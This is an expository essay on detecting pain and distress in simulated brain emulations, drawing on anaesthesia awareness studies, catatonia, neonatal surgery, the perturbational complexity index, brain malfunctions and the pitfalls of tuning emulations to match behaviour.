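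Richard Lennertz, Robert Sanders and colleagues repeated the test in 338 people aged 18 to 40, and 37 of them (11%) responded. About half of those indicated pain, according to Medical Brief. To see whether patients understood the request, the researchers also read out a nonsense statement. Thirteen patients responded only to the command and four only to the nonsense, so at least a few squeezes were not responses to the command. The University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia 1 in 10 people may be conscious* (2022) adds that nobody remembered the commands, although one participant clearly recalled the surgery.

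Nearly all of these patients forgot being awake, so the developer should question the emulated man during a run and give little weight to what he remembers later.

Pandit (2025) reports in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* that patients in the forearm studies almost never move the free hand to get attention, but do move it when asked. An emulation with one working connection to a simulated hand could likewise be in pain but not signal it until asked.

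Pandit does not accept that a squeeze proves consciousness. Lightly anaesthetised patients who have had no paralysing drug jerk and grimace during surgery, but nobody has reported one who obeyed a command. Patients with one unparalysed arm can obey commands with it, but it does not jerk during surgery. Pandit concludes that paralysis changes the state of the brain, so the technique may partly create the responsiveness it detects. Some patients signalled pain with a second squeeze, which is hard to explain without any awareness, but the response rate may not apply to patients who can move freely.

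### When commands to move get no reply

A large British audit that Pandit describes found accidental awareness in about 1 in 8,000 anaesthetics with a paralysing drug and 1 in 136,000 without one. This may be partly because an unparalysed patient who starts to wake will move, and the anaesthetist will notice and give more anaesthetic. But only paralysed patients suffered lasting psychological trauma. They found being unable to move more distressing than pain, and some described feeling entombed.

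In Pandit's explanation, the cortex receives a copy of each movement command, called the efference copy, along with the sensation that prompted it. When the limb moves, its touch and position sensors send back signals, which the cortex compares with the command. If the two match, the cortex has little to do, and the movement can remain automatic. If the limb fails to move, the mismatch arouses the cortex, which sends stronger commands. In a completely paralysed patient, every command fails, and Pandit thinks the growing mismatch can wake a lightly anaesthetised brain and make the experience traumatic.

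This theory is still speculative, but it directly concerns an emulation whose brain sends motor commands but gets no response from a body. If Pandit is right, disconnecting the body would make an emulation look calm while adding a new source of distress, even in an experiment without heat or injury.

A developer can reduce this risk without finishing the body. She can send the brain the position and touch signals it would receive if each limb moved as commanded. A crude model of a limb might be enough to remove the largest mismatches. She can also start two runs from one snapshot, one with these signals and one without, and compare how often and how strongly the brain repeats its commands. If the commands escalate only in the run without feedback, she should not leave the emulation disconnected for long.

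Anaesthetists have brain monitors for patients who cannot move, but these monitors can fail for reasons that also apply to emulations. One monitor converts EEG into a score from 0 to 100, and British guidance treats a score of 55 to 60 as anaesthesia deep enough for surgery. When researchers paralysed awake volunteers, scores fell as low as 44. Pandit suggests that some of the fast activity in an ordinary recording comes from muscles, which would explain why paralysis lowers the score. An emulation without muscles might also score low while awake.

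A developer also cannot rely on the slow frontal rhythms that usually accompany anaesthesia. The main finding of another forearm study, by Gaskell, Hight and colleagues (2017), is stated in its title, *Frontal alpha-delta EEG does not preclude volitional response during anaesthesia*.

### Catatonia

People with catatonia may sit or stand motionless for hours, say nothing, and keep an arm in whatever position someone places it. Catatonia can accompany depression, schizophrenia and various physical illnesses. The patients' nerves and muscles work, and many begin to move and speak within hours of taking lorazepam, a sedative that strengthens inhibition in the brain.

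Some people who have recovered from catatonia describe having been terrified. In the 1990s the psychiatrist Georg Northoff and colleagues compared what catatonic patients and people with Parkinson's disease said about being unable to move. The people with Parkinson's were troubled by their immobility, while the catatonic patients tended to describe paying little attention to it and feeling overwhelming emotions, especially anxiety. Other patients remember little of the episode, so we can't tell from these accounts how often catatonia involves fear.

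Catatonia matters in the later stages of an emulation, when a body and a working controller are in place. A motionless mouse at that stage might be resting, or its brain might be actively suppressing movement. If the emulation includes the receptors on which lorazepam acts, a developer can give a simulated dose to a copy and see whether it gets up and explores. A mouse that was only resting should become drowsier. If the copy gets up, the developer has reason to suspect that something was suppressing its movement. But lorazepam also relieves anxiety, so the copy's calm behaviour afterwards is not evidence of what it felt before. A human emulation could describe the earlier state if it remembered it.

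### Operating on newborns

Until the late 1980s, surgeons in several countries operated on many newborns with little or no anaesthesia. Doctors feared that anaesthetics would kill a sick baby. Many also believed that a newborn's nervous system was too immature to feel pain, or that pain did no harm if the child could not remember it. In 1985 Jeffrey Lawson, a premature baby in Washington, was given a drug that paralysed him but nothing to relieve pain during heart surgery. He died a few weeks later. His mother learned how the surgery had been done only after his death, and her campaign brought the practice to public attention.

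Paralysed babies could not cry or struggle, so the anaesthetist Kanwaljeet Anand looked for other signs. In a trial published in 1987, he and his colleagues gave 16 premature babies who needed heart surgery a paralysing drug and nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic. Half of the babies, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, a strong opioid. The babies without fentanyl released much more adrenaline and other stress hormones, and had more complications afterwards.

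In a second trial, published in 1992, Anand and Paul Hickey gave 30 newborns high doses of another opioid during and after heart surgery, and gave 15 a lighter anaesthetic followed by morphine. Four of the 15 died and none of the 30 did. By then, professional bodies had begun telling doctors to give newborns anaesthesia.

Stress hormones can rise without felt pain, so neither trial proved that the babies suffered. Even without that proof, Anand removed the main argument for withholding the drugs by showing that treating the babies as though they could suffer improved their health.

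A developer can use the same design on an emulated brain without a body. She starts two runs from one snapshot, sends the heat signal in both, and applies a simulated opioid in one. If the emulation has no hormones, she can record the neurons in the hypothalamus that would trigger their release. A smaller response with the opioid suggests that the emulation has a working stress system and that the drug reaches it. As with the babies, this doesn't show whether the emulation feels pain, but the opioid gives her a simple way to reduce the stress response.

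### Measuring the brain's response to a pulse

All of these methods need either some cooperation or a particular chemical response. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) needs neither. Researchers stimulate the brain directly and measure how complicated the resulting activity is. Casali (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, introduced it. The calculation has five steps, most of which *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* summarises:

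1. **Stimulate.** A coil held against the head sends a brief magnetic pulse into the cortex. The researchers repeat the pulse many times and average the responses.
2. **Record.** About 60 electrodes on the scalp pick up the brain's activity for the next 300 milliseconds. A model estimates where in the cortex it came from, and a statistical test converts it into a table of ones and zeros, with a one wherever the pulse changed the activity of a place at a given moment.
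3. **Compress.** An algorithm reads through the table and counts how many new patterns it meets. For example, it divides the regular string 0101010101010101 into three patterns, and the irregular string 0001101001000101, which is equally long, into six.
4. **Normalise.** A brain would otherwise score higher simply because the pulse affected more of it. The correction is

   PCI = c × log₂(L) / (L × H)

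Here c is the number of patterns, L is the number of entries in the table, and H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the share of ones. The researchers stimulate several places and compare the highest score with a threshold of 0.31.

In deep sleep, a pulse tends to produce either a response that stays near the coil or a simple wave that looks the same everywhere, and both compress well. In an awake brain, regions respond in different ways and affect one another, so the table is hard to compress. Scores run from 0 to about 0.7, according to the University of Liège. Among Casali's first patients, unconscious patients scored 0.19 to 0.31, minimally conscious patients 0.32 to 0.49, and two patients with locked-in syndrome 0.51 to 0.62.

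The main validation is *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues, 2016). The researchers first measured 150 healthy or communicative brain-injured people who could confirm whether they had been conscious, for example after waking from sleep or anaesthesia. A threshold of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious states without error, but the researchers had chosen the threshold to fit these people, so that result is biased in its favour. In a fairer test on 38 minimally conscious patients, the same threshold detected consciousness in 36 (94.7%).

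*Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* reports similar results from a second group. The index detected 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients (92%). It also put 4 of 11 vegetative patients in the conscious range, compared with 9 of 43 in the earlier study. Casarotto and colleagues suggest that such patients may keep a capacity for consciousness that does not show in their behaviour. Their scores could also be false positives, and nobody can tell which without the patients' own testimony.

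The benchmark depends on memory, so a sleeper who had an experience and forgot it would count as unconscious. The review *General Anesthesia* notes that asking people after they recover misses many events that leave no explicit memory.

### The index in an emulation

The developer can calculate the index for an emulation by injecting current directly into a patch of simulated cortex and recording every neuron. This requires no language, so it also works for the mouse. Alessandro Arena and colleagues have measured a faster version of the index in living rats.

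The developer should average the responses to many pulses, using different random numbers, and keep only the responses that recur. Comparing one run with the pulse and one without it from the same snapshot, as she did with heat, could mislead her. In a large network, a single extra spike can spread into differences everywhere, which would look complex even if the network were doing nothing organised.

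The threshold of 0.31 applies to estimates from human scalp recordings, not to single neurons. For a human emulation, she can calculate what 60 scalp electrodes would have recorded and apply the published method to that. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a 2026 expert review, describes a faster version that needs fewer electrodes and still has 91.9% sensitivity. For the mouse, she would have to find a new threshold by measuring living mice awake and under anaesthetic. She can then check that the emulation's score drops when she simulates an anaesthetic.

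Like a neural signature, a high score on the index cannot show that software can feel. The index was inspired by integrated information theory, which, as explained earlier, implies that an emulation on an ordinary computer feels almost nothing. Anyone who trusts the index because of that theory should therefore disregard a high score in an emulation. It is possible to reject the theory and still trust the index because it worked in 150 people, but those people all had living brains, so their results don't establish whether software can feel.

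A high score also doesn't show whether an experience is pleasant or unpleasant. People who are dreaming pleasantly, solving a puzzle or lying in pain can all score in the conscious range. The developer can use the index only to judge whether her emulation resembles a brain that can feel something.

### What a negative result is worth

Several of these studies report how often a test missed people known to be aware, and from that rate one can estimate how reassuring a negative result should be. The last column of this table assumes a 50% chance of awareness before the test and no false alarms. The second assumption makes a negative result as reassuring as possible.

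| Test | Known cases that it missed | Chance of awareness after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Following commands, EEG only | 29 of 37 (78%) | 44% |
| Following commands, fMRI only | 22 of 32 (69%) | 41% |
| Following commands, both methods | 18 of 43 (42%) | 30% |
| PCI, both patient studies combined | 3 of 50 (6%) | 6% |

The first three rows come from the visibly responsive patients that Bodien and colleagues studied, and the last row comes from minimally conscious patients. If an emulation does not understand language, its failure to follow commands leaves the chance at 50%.

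Suppose that software can feel and that an aware emulation in this experiment would be in distress 40% of the time, which is an invented figure. The chance that the emulated man is in distress starts at 20%. It falls to 12% if he fails the command test with both methods, and to about 2% if his PCI is low. If he passes either test, it rises to 40% and stays there until the developer finds out how he feels.

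The PCI figure is by far the most reassuring, but only if the index works as well in the emulation as in patients, which nobody has tested. It also applies only to the moment of the pulse. Patients' awareness fluctuates, and an emulation that scores low in simulated deep sleep may be awake a few minutes later. The developer can measure one moment more precisely by repeating the test from the same snapshot, but she has to sample many moments to learn whether the emulation is ever aware.

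## How malfunction breaks the indicators

The accuracy figures for the perturbational complexity index, the mouse grimace scale and the Neurologic Pain Signature come from tests on living brains, most of them healthy and the rest with known injuries. An unfinished emulation may have thousands of wrong settings that nobody has located. These faults can cause an indicator to give a false alarm or to miss distress, however severe.

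Epilepsy, stroke and Parkinson's disease cause similar failures in people. Because many patients can describe what they felt, their cases show how a fault can produce the sign of a feeling without the feeling, or the reverse.

### Too much excitation or inhibition

If an emulation's excitatory synapses are slightly too strong, or its inhibitory ones too weak, activity can spread and synchronise as it does in an epileptic seizure. How a seizure feels depends on which parts of the brain it reaches. In a tonic-clonic seizure, which involves both halves of the brain, people lose consciousness, stiffen and jerk. Many also cry out at the start, which can sound like agony but happens because their chest muscles force air through the throat, not because they are in pain.

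A seizure in one part of the brain can leave a person conscious and terrified. According to *The localization and lateralization of fear aura and its surgical prognostic value*, this fear usually arises in the temporal or frontal lobes, but it occasionally starts further back. *Ictal fear of death with preserved context dependent speech and postictal amnesia* describes a man who shouted during seizures that he was dying. He spoke Urdu or English to his mother and only English to hospital staff, and he mentioned his dead sister. His speech was too well suited to his listeners to dismiss as automatic. Afterwards he remembered nothing, so a doctor who questioned him the next day would not have learned of the fear.

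Brain activity can mislead too. *Occipital Lobe Epilepsy With Ictal Fear* describes a patient who felt fear during a seizure that began towards the back of the brain, on the left. Electrodes inside the brain recorded the seizure but detected no activation of the amygdala. They sample only a few places, so part of the amygdala may have been active, but a monitor that relied on them to detect amygdala activity would have missed the fear.

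Excess excitation can also make a neural signature give a false alarm. In the three-voxel example, harmless warmth gave a response of 0.85, below the threshold of 1.40. If a fault doubles the activity in every voxel, the response rises to 1.70 and the signature flags the warmth as pain. If excess inhibition halves the activity that a painful pulse produces, the response falls from 1.65 to 0.83 and the signature misses the pain.

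Cosine similarity avoids this error. It gives 0.73 for the warmth and 0.83 for the painful pulse, whether a fault doubles or halves the activity in every region. But a real imbalance is unlikely to change every region by the same factor.

Excess excitation may lower the perturbational complexity index even if the emulation is awake and afraid, because a synchronised network tends to respond to a pulse with a simple wave, as a sleeping brain does. Excess inhibition can suppress almost every indicator. This may correctly reflect an absence of distress, since many anaesthetics work by strengthening inhibition, but it may also mean that only the output circuits have shut down.

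### Missing neuromodulators

Some circuits need chemicals called neuromodulators to run, even if their wiring is perfect. *Neuromodulation Enables Temperature Robustness and Coupling Between Fast and Slow Oscillator Circuits* compares two circuits that control a crab's stomach. One has its own pacemaker and runs throughout the animal's life. The other, which drives chewing, starts only when neurons elsewhere excite it. An emulation without neuromodulators may likewise have some circuits that work and others that never start.

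In Parkinson's disease, the brain loses neurons that release dopamine. Many patients develop a stiff, almost expressionless face, although they still have feelings. A similar fault in an emulation would suppress the facial movements that the grimace scale measures, even if the emulation were in distress.

The same fault can cause a false alarm in the sugar test. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson studied rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the brain regions involved in reward. The rats no longer ate on their own, but they still licked their lips, as other rats do, when researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. They seemed to have lost the motivation to seek food, but not the pleasure of tasting it. An emulated mouse in this condition might ignore both bottles, and a developer might conclude that it was miserable.

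Missing neuromodulators can also change the pain itself. Brainstem neurons release serotonin and noradrenaline into the spinal cord, which can weaken or strengthen pain signals. If the builders leave these chemicals out, an emulated mouse might feel more pain than a living one while showing less of it on its face.

### Cut and crossed pathways

After a stroke, or in motor neurone disease, some people burst into tears at a trivial remark but say they are not sad. The usual explanation is that the damage has cut pathways that normally control the crying circuits in the brainstem. Similarly, some people with a small malformation in the hypothalamus have seizures that make them laugh without finding anything funny. A human emulation with such a fault might sob while comfortable or laugh while in pain.

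Unprovoked crying can come with real distress. In 1999, doctors in Paris reported testing an electrode in the brain of a woman with Parkinson's disease who had no history of depression. A small current through one of the electrode's contacts made her slump, weep and say that she no longer wanted to live. Her despair lifted within about 90 seconds after they switched the current off.

The Paris patient and the stroke patients could say which kind of crying they had, but an emulated mouse cannot, so its developer would need another indicator. If the mouse has unexplained fits of squeaking, the developer could check whether it later avoids the room where they happened. Avoidance would suggest that the fits feel bad, provided the mouse can learn about places.

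In central post-stroke pain, a stroke damages the pathway that carries pain and temperature signals through the brain, and weeks or months later the patient feels burning or freezing pain in a limb that has no injury. The patient is often less able to feel heat and cold in that limb. A Danish study in the 1990s found the condition in 8% of stroke patients.

Most of the hot-plate tests would fail to detect pain in an emulated mouse with the same fault. The mouse might barely react to the plate, and blocking its nociceptors would not relieve the pain. Like a low mood, the pain would be present in both the heated and unheated runs. Even the test for painkiller-seeking might fail, since opioids often do little for central pain.

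After a complete spinal cord injury, a person's leg may pull away from a pinprick that the person cannot feel, because the reflex runs through the cord below the injury. The same person may have constant burning pain in that leg. Limb withdrawal, used as an indicator of pain, would give a false alarm for the pinprick and miss the burning.

Crossed pathways occur when tracing software joins two neighbouring fibres by mistake. If a fibre for gentle touch feeds into a pain pathway, the emulated mouse flinches from its bedding. The bedding may really hurt, though the developer may call the flinch a false alarm because bedding is normally harmless. If the crossing is in the motor pathways instead, only the movement is wrong. The developer can tell these cases apart by checking whether the bedding activates the neurons that respond to a pinprick, and whether silencing those neurons stops the flinching.

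### Wrong timing

The neurons in an emulation can fire in the wrong order even when every connection is in the right place. Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated the circuit behind the pyloric rhythm, which moves part of a lobster's stomach, in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004). In the living animal, a pacemaker inhibits two other kinds of neuron, which then fire one after the other. In some simulated circuits, they fired in reverse order. The neuron that should have fired second recovered sooner because it received mostly fast inhibition, while the other received mostly slow inhibition.

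Timing errors can affect learning, because a mouse learns to avoid a room only if its brain links the room with the pain. If the heat signal arrives much too late, the mouse may learn to fear whatever happened next, or may not learn to fear anything. Timing errors can also shorten or prolong a feeling. In the air-puff experiments, the unpleasantness seemed to accompany the slower activity that followed the first signal. If that activity fades too quickly in an emulation, the mouse may blink and feel nothing further. If it fades too slowly, one puff might cause an hour of distress, or leave the eyelids half closed for an hour without any distress.

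Indicators with a fixed time window are especially vulnerable. If signals take twice as long as they should, much of the response to a pulse may fall outside the window used to calculate the perturbational complexity index. Running the whole emulation slowly does not cause this problem, as long as the developer measures the window in simulated time.

### Averages of several brains

A team that lacks measurements from one brain may fill the gaps with averages from many. Suppose a circuit works only if two of its settings multiply to about 9. One healthy mouse has settings of 1 and 9, and another has 9 and 1. The averages are 5 and 5, which multiply to 25, so a circuit built from them would not work.

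Jorge Golowasch, Eve Marder and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2002 with model neurons that had different combinations of ion-channel settings but each fired a single spike per burst. When they gave a new model neuron the average of those settings, it fired three spikes per burst.

Averaging can cause any of the other faults, so its effect on a particular indicator is hard to predict. It also means there is no original person whose pain ratings or brain scans the developer can check against the emulation's.

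| Fault | Possible false alarms | Indicators that may fall silent |
|---|---|---|
| Too much excitation | Thrashing, cries, signatures that add up activity | Complexity index, following commands, later self-report |
| Too much inhibition | Stillness that looks like helplessness | Almost all of them |
| Missing neuromodulators | Loss of interest in sugar, passivity | Grimace, tests of lasting mood, painkiller-seeking if opioid signalling is missing |
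| Cut pathways | Reflex withdrawal, crying without sadness | Self-report, hot-plate tests, painkiller-seeking in central pain |
| Crossed pathways | Flinching, if only the motor pathways are crossed | Reports and licking that depend on locating the harm |
| Wrong timing | Eye closure or other reactions that outlast the feeling | Place avoidance, anything measured in a fixed window |
| Averaged settings | Unpredictable | Unpredictable, and no original to compare with |

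The table treats each fault separately, but an early emulation will probably have several. For example, a missing neuromodulator could prevent the thrashing that too much excitation would otherwise cause, and leave the mouse looking calm.

### Emma before she could think

In Bradley and Saad's story, an emulation named Emma starts with averaged settings. At first her processing is so incoherent that it would be a stretch to say she believes or wants anything, and it is unclear whether she can be conscious. After the computational equivalent of several million years of brain activity, her thinking resembles a dream or a psychosis, and she plausibly has fragmented sensations and emotions. She needs roughly another million years of trial and error before she can think coherently.

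OpenMind, the fictional company that builds Emma, could watch for brain states that accompany suffering in people and keep her out of them. Bradley and Saad think this would be unreliable at best, because much of Emma's training puts her in states well outside the normal human range. They add that the company's incentive is to prevent the appearance of suffering. A monitor that gives no warning in unfamiliar states would satisfy that incentive even if Emma were suffering.

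They also raise the possibility of "alien harms", forms of suffering that people cannot experience or imagine. A bat's sonar presumably gives it experiences unlike any of ours, and an unusual mind might likewise suffer in its own ways. Developers cannot test for a harm that nobody can describe, but the possibility is a reason not to treat any list of indicators as complete.

The story is a thought experiment, and its millions of years are an assumption. A team that copied one well-preserved brain might start much closer to a working state. The argument about indicators still applies to a malfunction that lasts one afternoon, because the accuracy of a marker calibrated on ordinary human brains is unknown outside that range.

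Some emulations will be designed to malfunction. Bradley and Saad point to a 2024 project in which researchers simulated the brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease and remarked in passing that virtual interventions have no limits. Others may malfunction by accident. Sandberg warned in Live Science that flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations that "we have a duty to take care of".

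### Whether disorder is reassuring

Sandberg also told Ars Technica that activity unlike a living brain's would suggest that an emulation is not conscious, and that seizure-like activity would worry him more. This is a sensible rough guide, because most theories of consciousness require organised interaction between parts of the brain, and a network that produces only random noise has little of it.

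Seizure-like activity can accompany very different experiences. A person may be unconscious during a tonic-clonic seizure and terrified during a focal one, and a few people feel bliss during seizures. Seizure-like activity in an emulation is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it does not show that the emulation is suffering.

People with delirium can be severely distressed even though their thinking is disordered. William Breitbart and colleagues questioned 101 cancer patients who had recovered from delirium, and 54 could remember the episode. Those patients rated their distress at 3.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4. Quiet, withdrawn patients had been about as distressed as agitated ones. These patients were all conscious humans, so the study is not evidence about whether a noisier network would feel anything.

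Disorder can make an emulation less likely to be conscious but more likely to be in distress. Suppose, with invented figures, that a smoothly running emulation has a 90% chance of being conscious and, if it is, a 10% chance of being in distress. Its overall chance of distress is 9%. A disordered version might have only a 30% chance of being conscious but, if it is, a 60% chance of being in distress, which makes its overall chance of distress 18%.

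If a malfunctioning emulation is conscious, a central question is whether its experiences are usually unpleasant. Evidence from injured brains suggests that random errors cause suffering more often than pleasure. Strokes often leave people with lasting pain or depression but seldom with lasting bliss, and fear is one of the most common experiences that temporal lobe seizures produce. One possible reason is that a healthy brain constantly inhibits the systems that produce pain and fear, so damage to that inhibition activates them. This evidence is biased because people rarely see a doctor about feeling wonderful, but it is enough to reject the assumption that pleasant and unpleasant errors balance out.

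Extreme disorder, such as pure noise, is therefore some evidence against distress, but partial disorder mostly makes distress harder to recognise. Emma's dreamlike stage is more worrying than her incoherent one because she is organised enough to feel something that nobody can interpret.

### Normal behaviour from different settings

Some faults leave a circuit's activity looking normal. Prinz and colleagues varied the strengths of the seven synapses in their lobster circuit and used five or six versions of each neuron. They simulated every combination, 20,250,000 circuits, and compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters. Of these circuits, 452,516 (2.2%) fell within the living animals' range on all 15 features they measured, such as the length of each burst.

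These half a million circuits had little else in common. With one exception, each synapse could be anything from absent to the strongest value tested. Two circuits with nearly the same rhythm could differ at least threefold in many settings. Neuroscientists call this parameter degeneracy. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that it is so common because a circuit has far more settings than measurable features of its output, so many combinations lead to the same result. A mouse brain has vastly more settings than three neurons, so a developer who tunes an emulation until it behaves normally may have found only one of many solutions.

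*Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports that living crabs cope well with large changes in temperature or acidity, but that extreme changes make their stomach rhythms fail and expose differences between animals. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* found that almost indistinguishable rhythms failed at different temperatures in different crabs. In the cold, most circuits slowed and lost one type of neuron before stopping. In the heat, they failed in too many ways for a single description.

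An emulation that matches an animal in one condition may not match it in another. In *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, modellers had to set 31 values to reproduce the crab's rhythm at 10°C, and another 24 to keep it working as the temperature rose.

A connectome may lack the settings that matter most. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* randomly changed the settings of 100 models with similar rhythms. Every model was more robust to changes in its synapses than to changes in the ion channels within its neurons. The journal's editors cautioned that other kinds of circuit may behave differently. If the result holds in a mouse brain, even a perfect map of the synapses would omit the more sensitive settings, and the emulation's builders would have to guess them.

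Two versions of an emulated mouse might eat, sleep and explore identically on a cool floor but respond differently when the floor warms, as in a hot plate test. The pain circuits of one might settle within seconds, while those of the other keep firing for an hour. An indicator that passed every check on the cool floor could fail in the second mouse when the developer needs it.

If two emulated mice are oversensitive because of different ion channels, a simulated painkiller that blocks one of those channels may relieve only one mouse. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* notes that degeneracy, in which different mechanisms produce similar behavior, occurs in the sensory nerves of rats with nerve injuries.

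### Flagging unfamiliar states

A developer may not be able to interpret a strange state, but she can try to detect that it is strange. She records living mice in many conditions and measures how far the emulation's activity lies from theirs. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how features normally vary together. For two features it is

D² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

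Here z₁ and z₂ are how many standard deviations each feature is above or below its average, and r is the correlation between them. Suppose excitation and inhibition in a patch of cortex rise and fall together in living mice, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average in the emulation, D is about 1.5. If excitation is 1.5 above and inhibition 1.5 below, D is about 6.7. If the measurements follow bell curves, 99% of ordinary states have D below about 3, so she would flag only the second state, because its two readings almost never occur together in living mice, though neither is unusual alone.

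Sleep, waking and pain produce different patterns, so the developer should calculate the distance from each condition separately and use the smallest. The recordings must include mice in pain, because otherwise an accurate emulation of a mouse in severe pain would count as unfamiliar even though its indicators might still work.

The developer cannot estimate all the correlations among many features from only a few mice, so she has to summarise the activity of millions of neurons in perhaps a few dozen numbers. The flag will miss any fault that affects none of those numbers.

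Measuring the distance between settings instead of activity would not help much. A flag based on settings would go off for many healthy animals, because healthy circuits can have very different settings. In the model circuits of *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, which all had the same type of rhythm, seven of the 15 settings ranged over more than 94% of the allowed values.

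Responses to small disturbances are more promising. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* notes that brief injections of current can reveal differences between circuits that otherwise seem identical. The developer could give the same harmless pulses to living mice and to the emulation, and add the responses to her features. This might expose some hidden faults before anyone heats the floor, although a fault that appears only under strong stress could still go undetected.

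She can also widen the calibration range by including mice with epilepsy, nerve injuries or too little dopamine, which would show what activity and behaviour accompany those faults. For human emulations, people who can talk during focal seizures are especially useful, because they can report fear while researchers record their brain activity. But few patients have more than one or two of the faults that an early emulation might combine.

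A flagged state is unknown, but not necessarily painful. The flag measures only how far the state is from normal, and a blissful seizure, a terrifying one and an unusual form of unconsciousness could all be equally far. The flag's likelihood ratio for distress is also unknown, because nobody has a set of comparably strange brains whose feelings are known.

The flag changes how much weight the other indicators deserve. Suppose the chance of distress is 20% before the developer reads a signature with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Within the calibration range, a negative reading lowers the chance to about 3%, and a positive one raises it to 69%. Outside the range, those accuracy figures no longer apply. Unless she has other evidence about how the signature behaves there, she should leave the chance at 20% whatever the reading, and her monitor should display "unknown" instead of "normal".

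## Using the same evidence to test accuracy and distress

An emulated mouse steps onto a warm plate and licks its paw. The developer can take this as a sign that the emulation is accurate, because a living mouse does the same, and as a sign that the paw hurts. But the licking is good evidence of pain only if the emulation is accurate, and she is relying partly on the licking to judge that.

The same circularity affects evidence from grimaces, neural signatures and responses to morphine. How much it matters depends largely on whether anyone adjusted the emulation to produce these responses.

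### Two unknowns and one reaction

Three letters make the problem easier to follow:

- **F (fidelity).** The emulation's affective circuits, which produce pain, fear and mood, work as they do in the living mouse.
- **D (distress).** The emulation is in distress during this run.
- **R (reaction).** The emulation licks its paw when the plate warms.

The developer observes R and wants to know whether the circuits are accurate (F) and whether the emulation is in distress (D). The figures here are invented, on the assumption that software can feel. She starts with a 50% chance that the circuits are accurate. She sets the plate to a temperature that hurts living mice about half the time, so she gives an accurate emulation a 50% chance of distress. She uses the same figure for a faulty one because she has no better estimate.

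| Chance of licking | In distress | Not in distress |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate circuits | 90% | 10% |
| Faulty circuits | 20% | 20% |

A faulty emulation sometimes licks its paw by accident, and does so equally often whether or not it is in distress.

Suppose nobody used licking to build or adjust the emulation, so that R is a fresh prediction. Then

P(R if D) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

P(R if not D) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15

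The likelihood ratio is 3.7, so licking raises the chance of distress from 50% to 79%. If she had known the circuits were accurate, licking would have raised that chance to 90%. Licking also raises the chance that the circuits are accurate from 50% to 71%, because accurate circuits produce it in 50% of runs and faulty ones in 20%.

One observation can therefore support both conclusions, but it is a mistake to count it twice. If the developer uses her new figure of 71% for accuracy to reinterpret the same licking, she gets a likelihood ratio of 5.4 and a 95% chance of distress without having seen anything new.

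### After tuning

Suppose the emulation did not lick at first, and the developer tuned it until it did. Let t be the chance that tuning produces licking in a run that would otherwise have had none. Each probability p in the table above becomes p + (1 − p) × t.

| t | Likelihood ratio for distress | Chance of distress after licking | Chance of accurate circuits after licking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no tuning) | 3.7 | 79% | 71% |
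| 0.5 | 1.3 | 57% | 56% |
| 0.9 | 1.04 | 51% | 51% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

If tuning always succeeds, the licking is no longer evidence of either accuracy or distress. The tuning may have repaired the pain circuits, or changed only the last step before the tongue moves. The developer needs another observation to find out which.

Choosing between versions of an emulation has the same effect as tuning one. If a researcher builds ten emulations with faulty circuits, and each has an independent 20% chance of licking, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them will. She may keep one that licks and believe she never tuned anything.

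### When the mouse does not react

An emulated mouse that doesn't lick might be comfortable, or its circuits might be faulty. With the untuned figures, the absence of licking lowers the chance of distress only from 50% to 35%. In an emulation known to be accurate, it would lower the chance to 10%. Nearly nine-tenths of the remaining 35% comes from the possibility that the circuits are faulty and the mouse is in distress without licking.

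A developer who counts licking as success and stillness as a bug will never conclude that an accurate emulation was comfortable. She will adjust every still mouse until it licks, and licking will then have a likelihood ratio close to 1. She may also be tempted in the opposite direction, to publish the licking as proof of accuracy and then dismiss it as mere mechanics when someone asks about the animal's welfare. That would be consistent only if she had a separate reason to think that software cannot feel.

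### What the fly model's score covers

The best-known accuracy score of any emulation project comes from Shiu and colleagues, who checked 164 of their fly model's predictions against experiments on flies and found that 91% were correct. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, has since credited Eon's virtual fly with "91% behavior accuracy", and Futurism reported 95% for motor behaviour. But the 164 tests involved a brain model with no body, and most of them concerned what happens when researchers activate or silence particular neurons.

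The largest set of tests screened 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region. The researchers used light to activate each type in living flies and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them produced it. It predicted no movement for the other 95, but four of them did produce movement. In total, 101 of the 106 predictions were correct, or 95%, which may be where Futurism's figure comes from.

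However, only 14 of the 106 types moved the proboscis, so predicting "no movement" every time would have been 87% accurate. Sensitivity and specificity are more informative. The model correctly identified 10 of the 14 types that moved the proboscis (71% sensitivity) and 91 of the 92 that did not (99% specificity). Excluding the screen, its accuracy was 84%.

Some of the model's successes are better evidence than others. Its one adjustable constant was set to make sugar activate a proboscis motor neuron, so that response is not a test. The prediction about a group of taste neurons called Ir94e is stronger evidence. Earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to low salt, but the model predicted that they would inhibit feeding, and in living flies they did. The model also correctly predicted that strong bitter signals would stop a fly from responding to concentrated sugar and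 that strong Ir94e signals would not.

Grooming was a separate check because the researchers had not chosen the constant to fit grooming. Two groups of touch neurons in the antenna connect directly to the same grooming neuron. The model predicted that only one group would excite this neuron strongly, and recordings from living flies matched this prediction.

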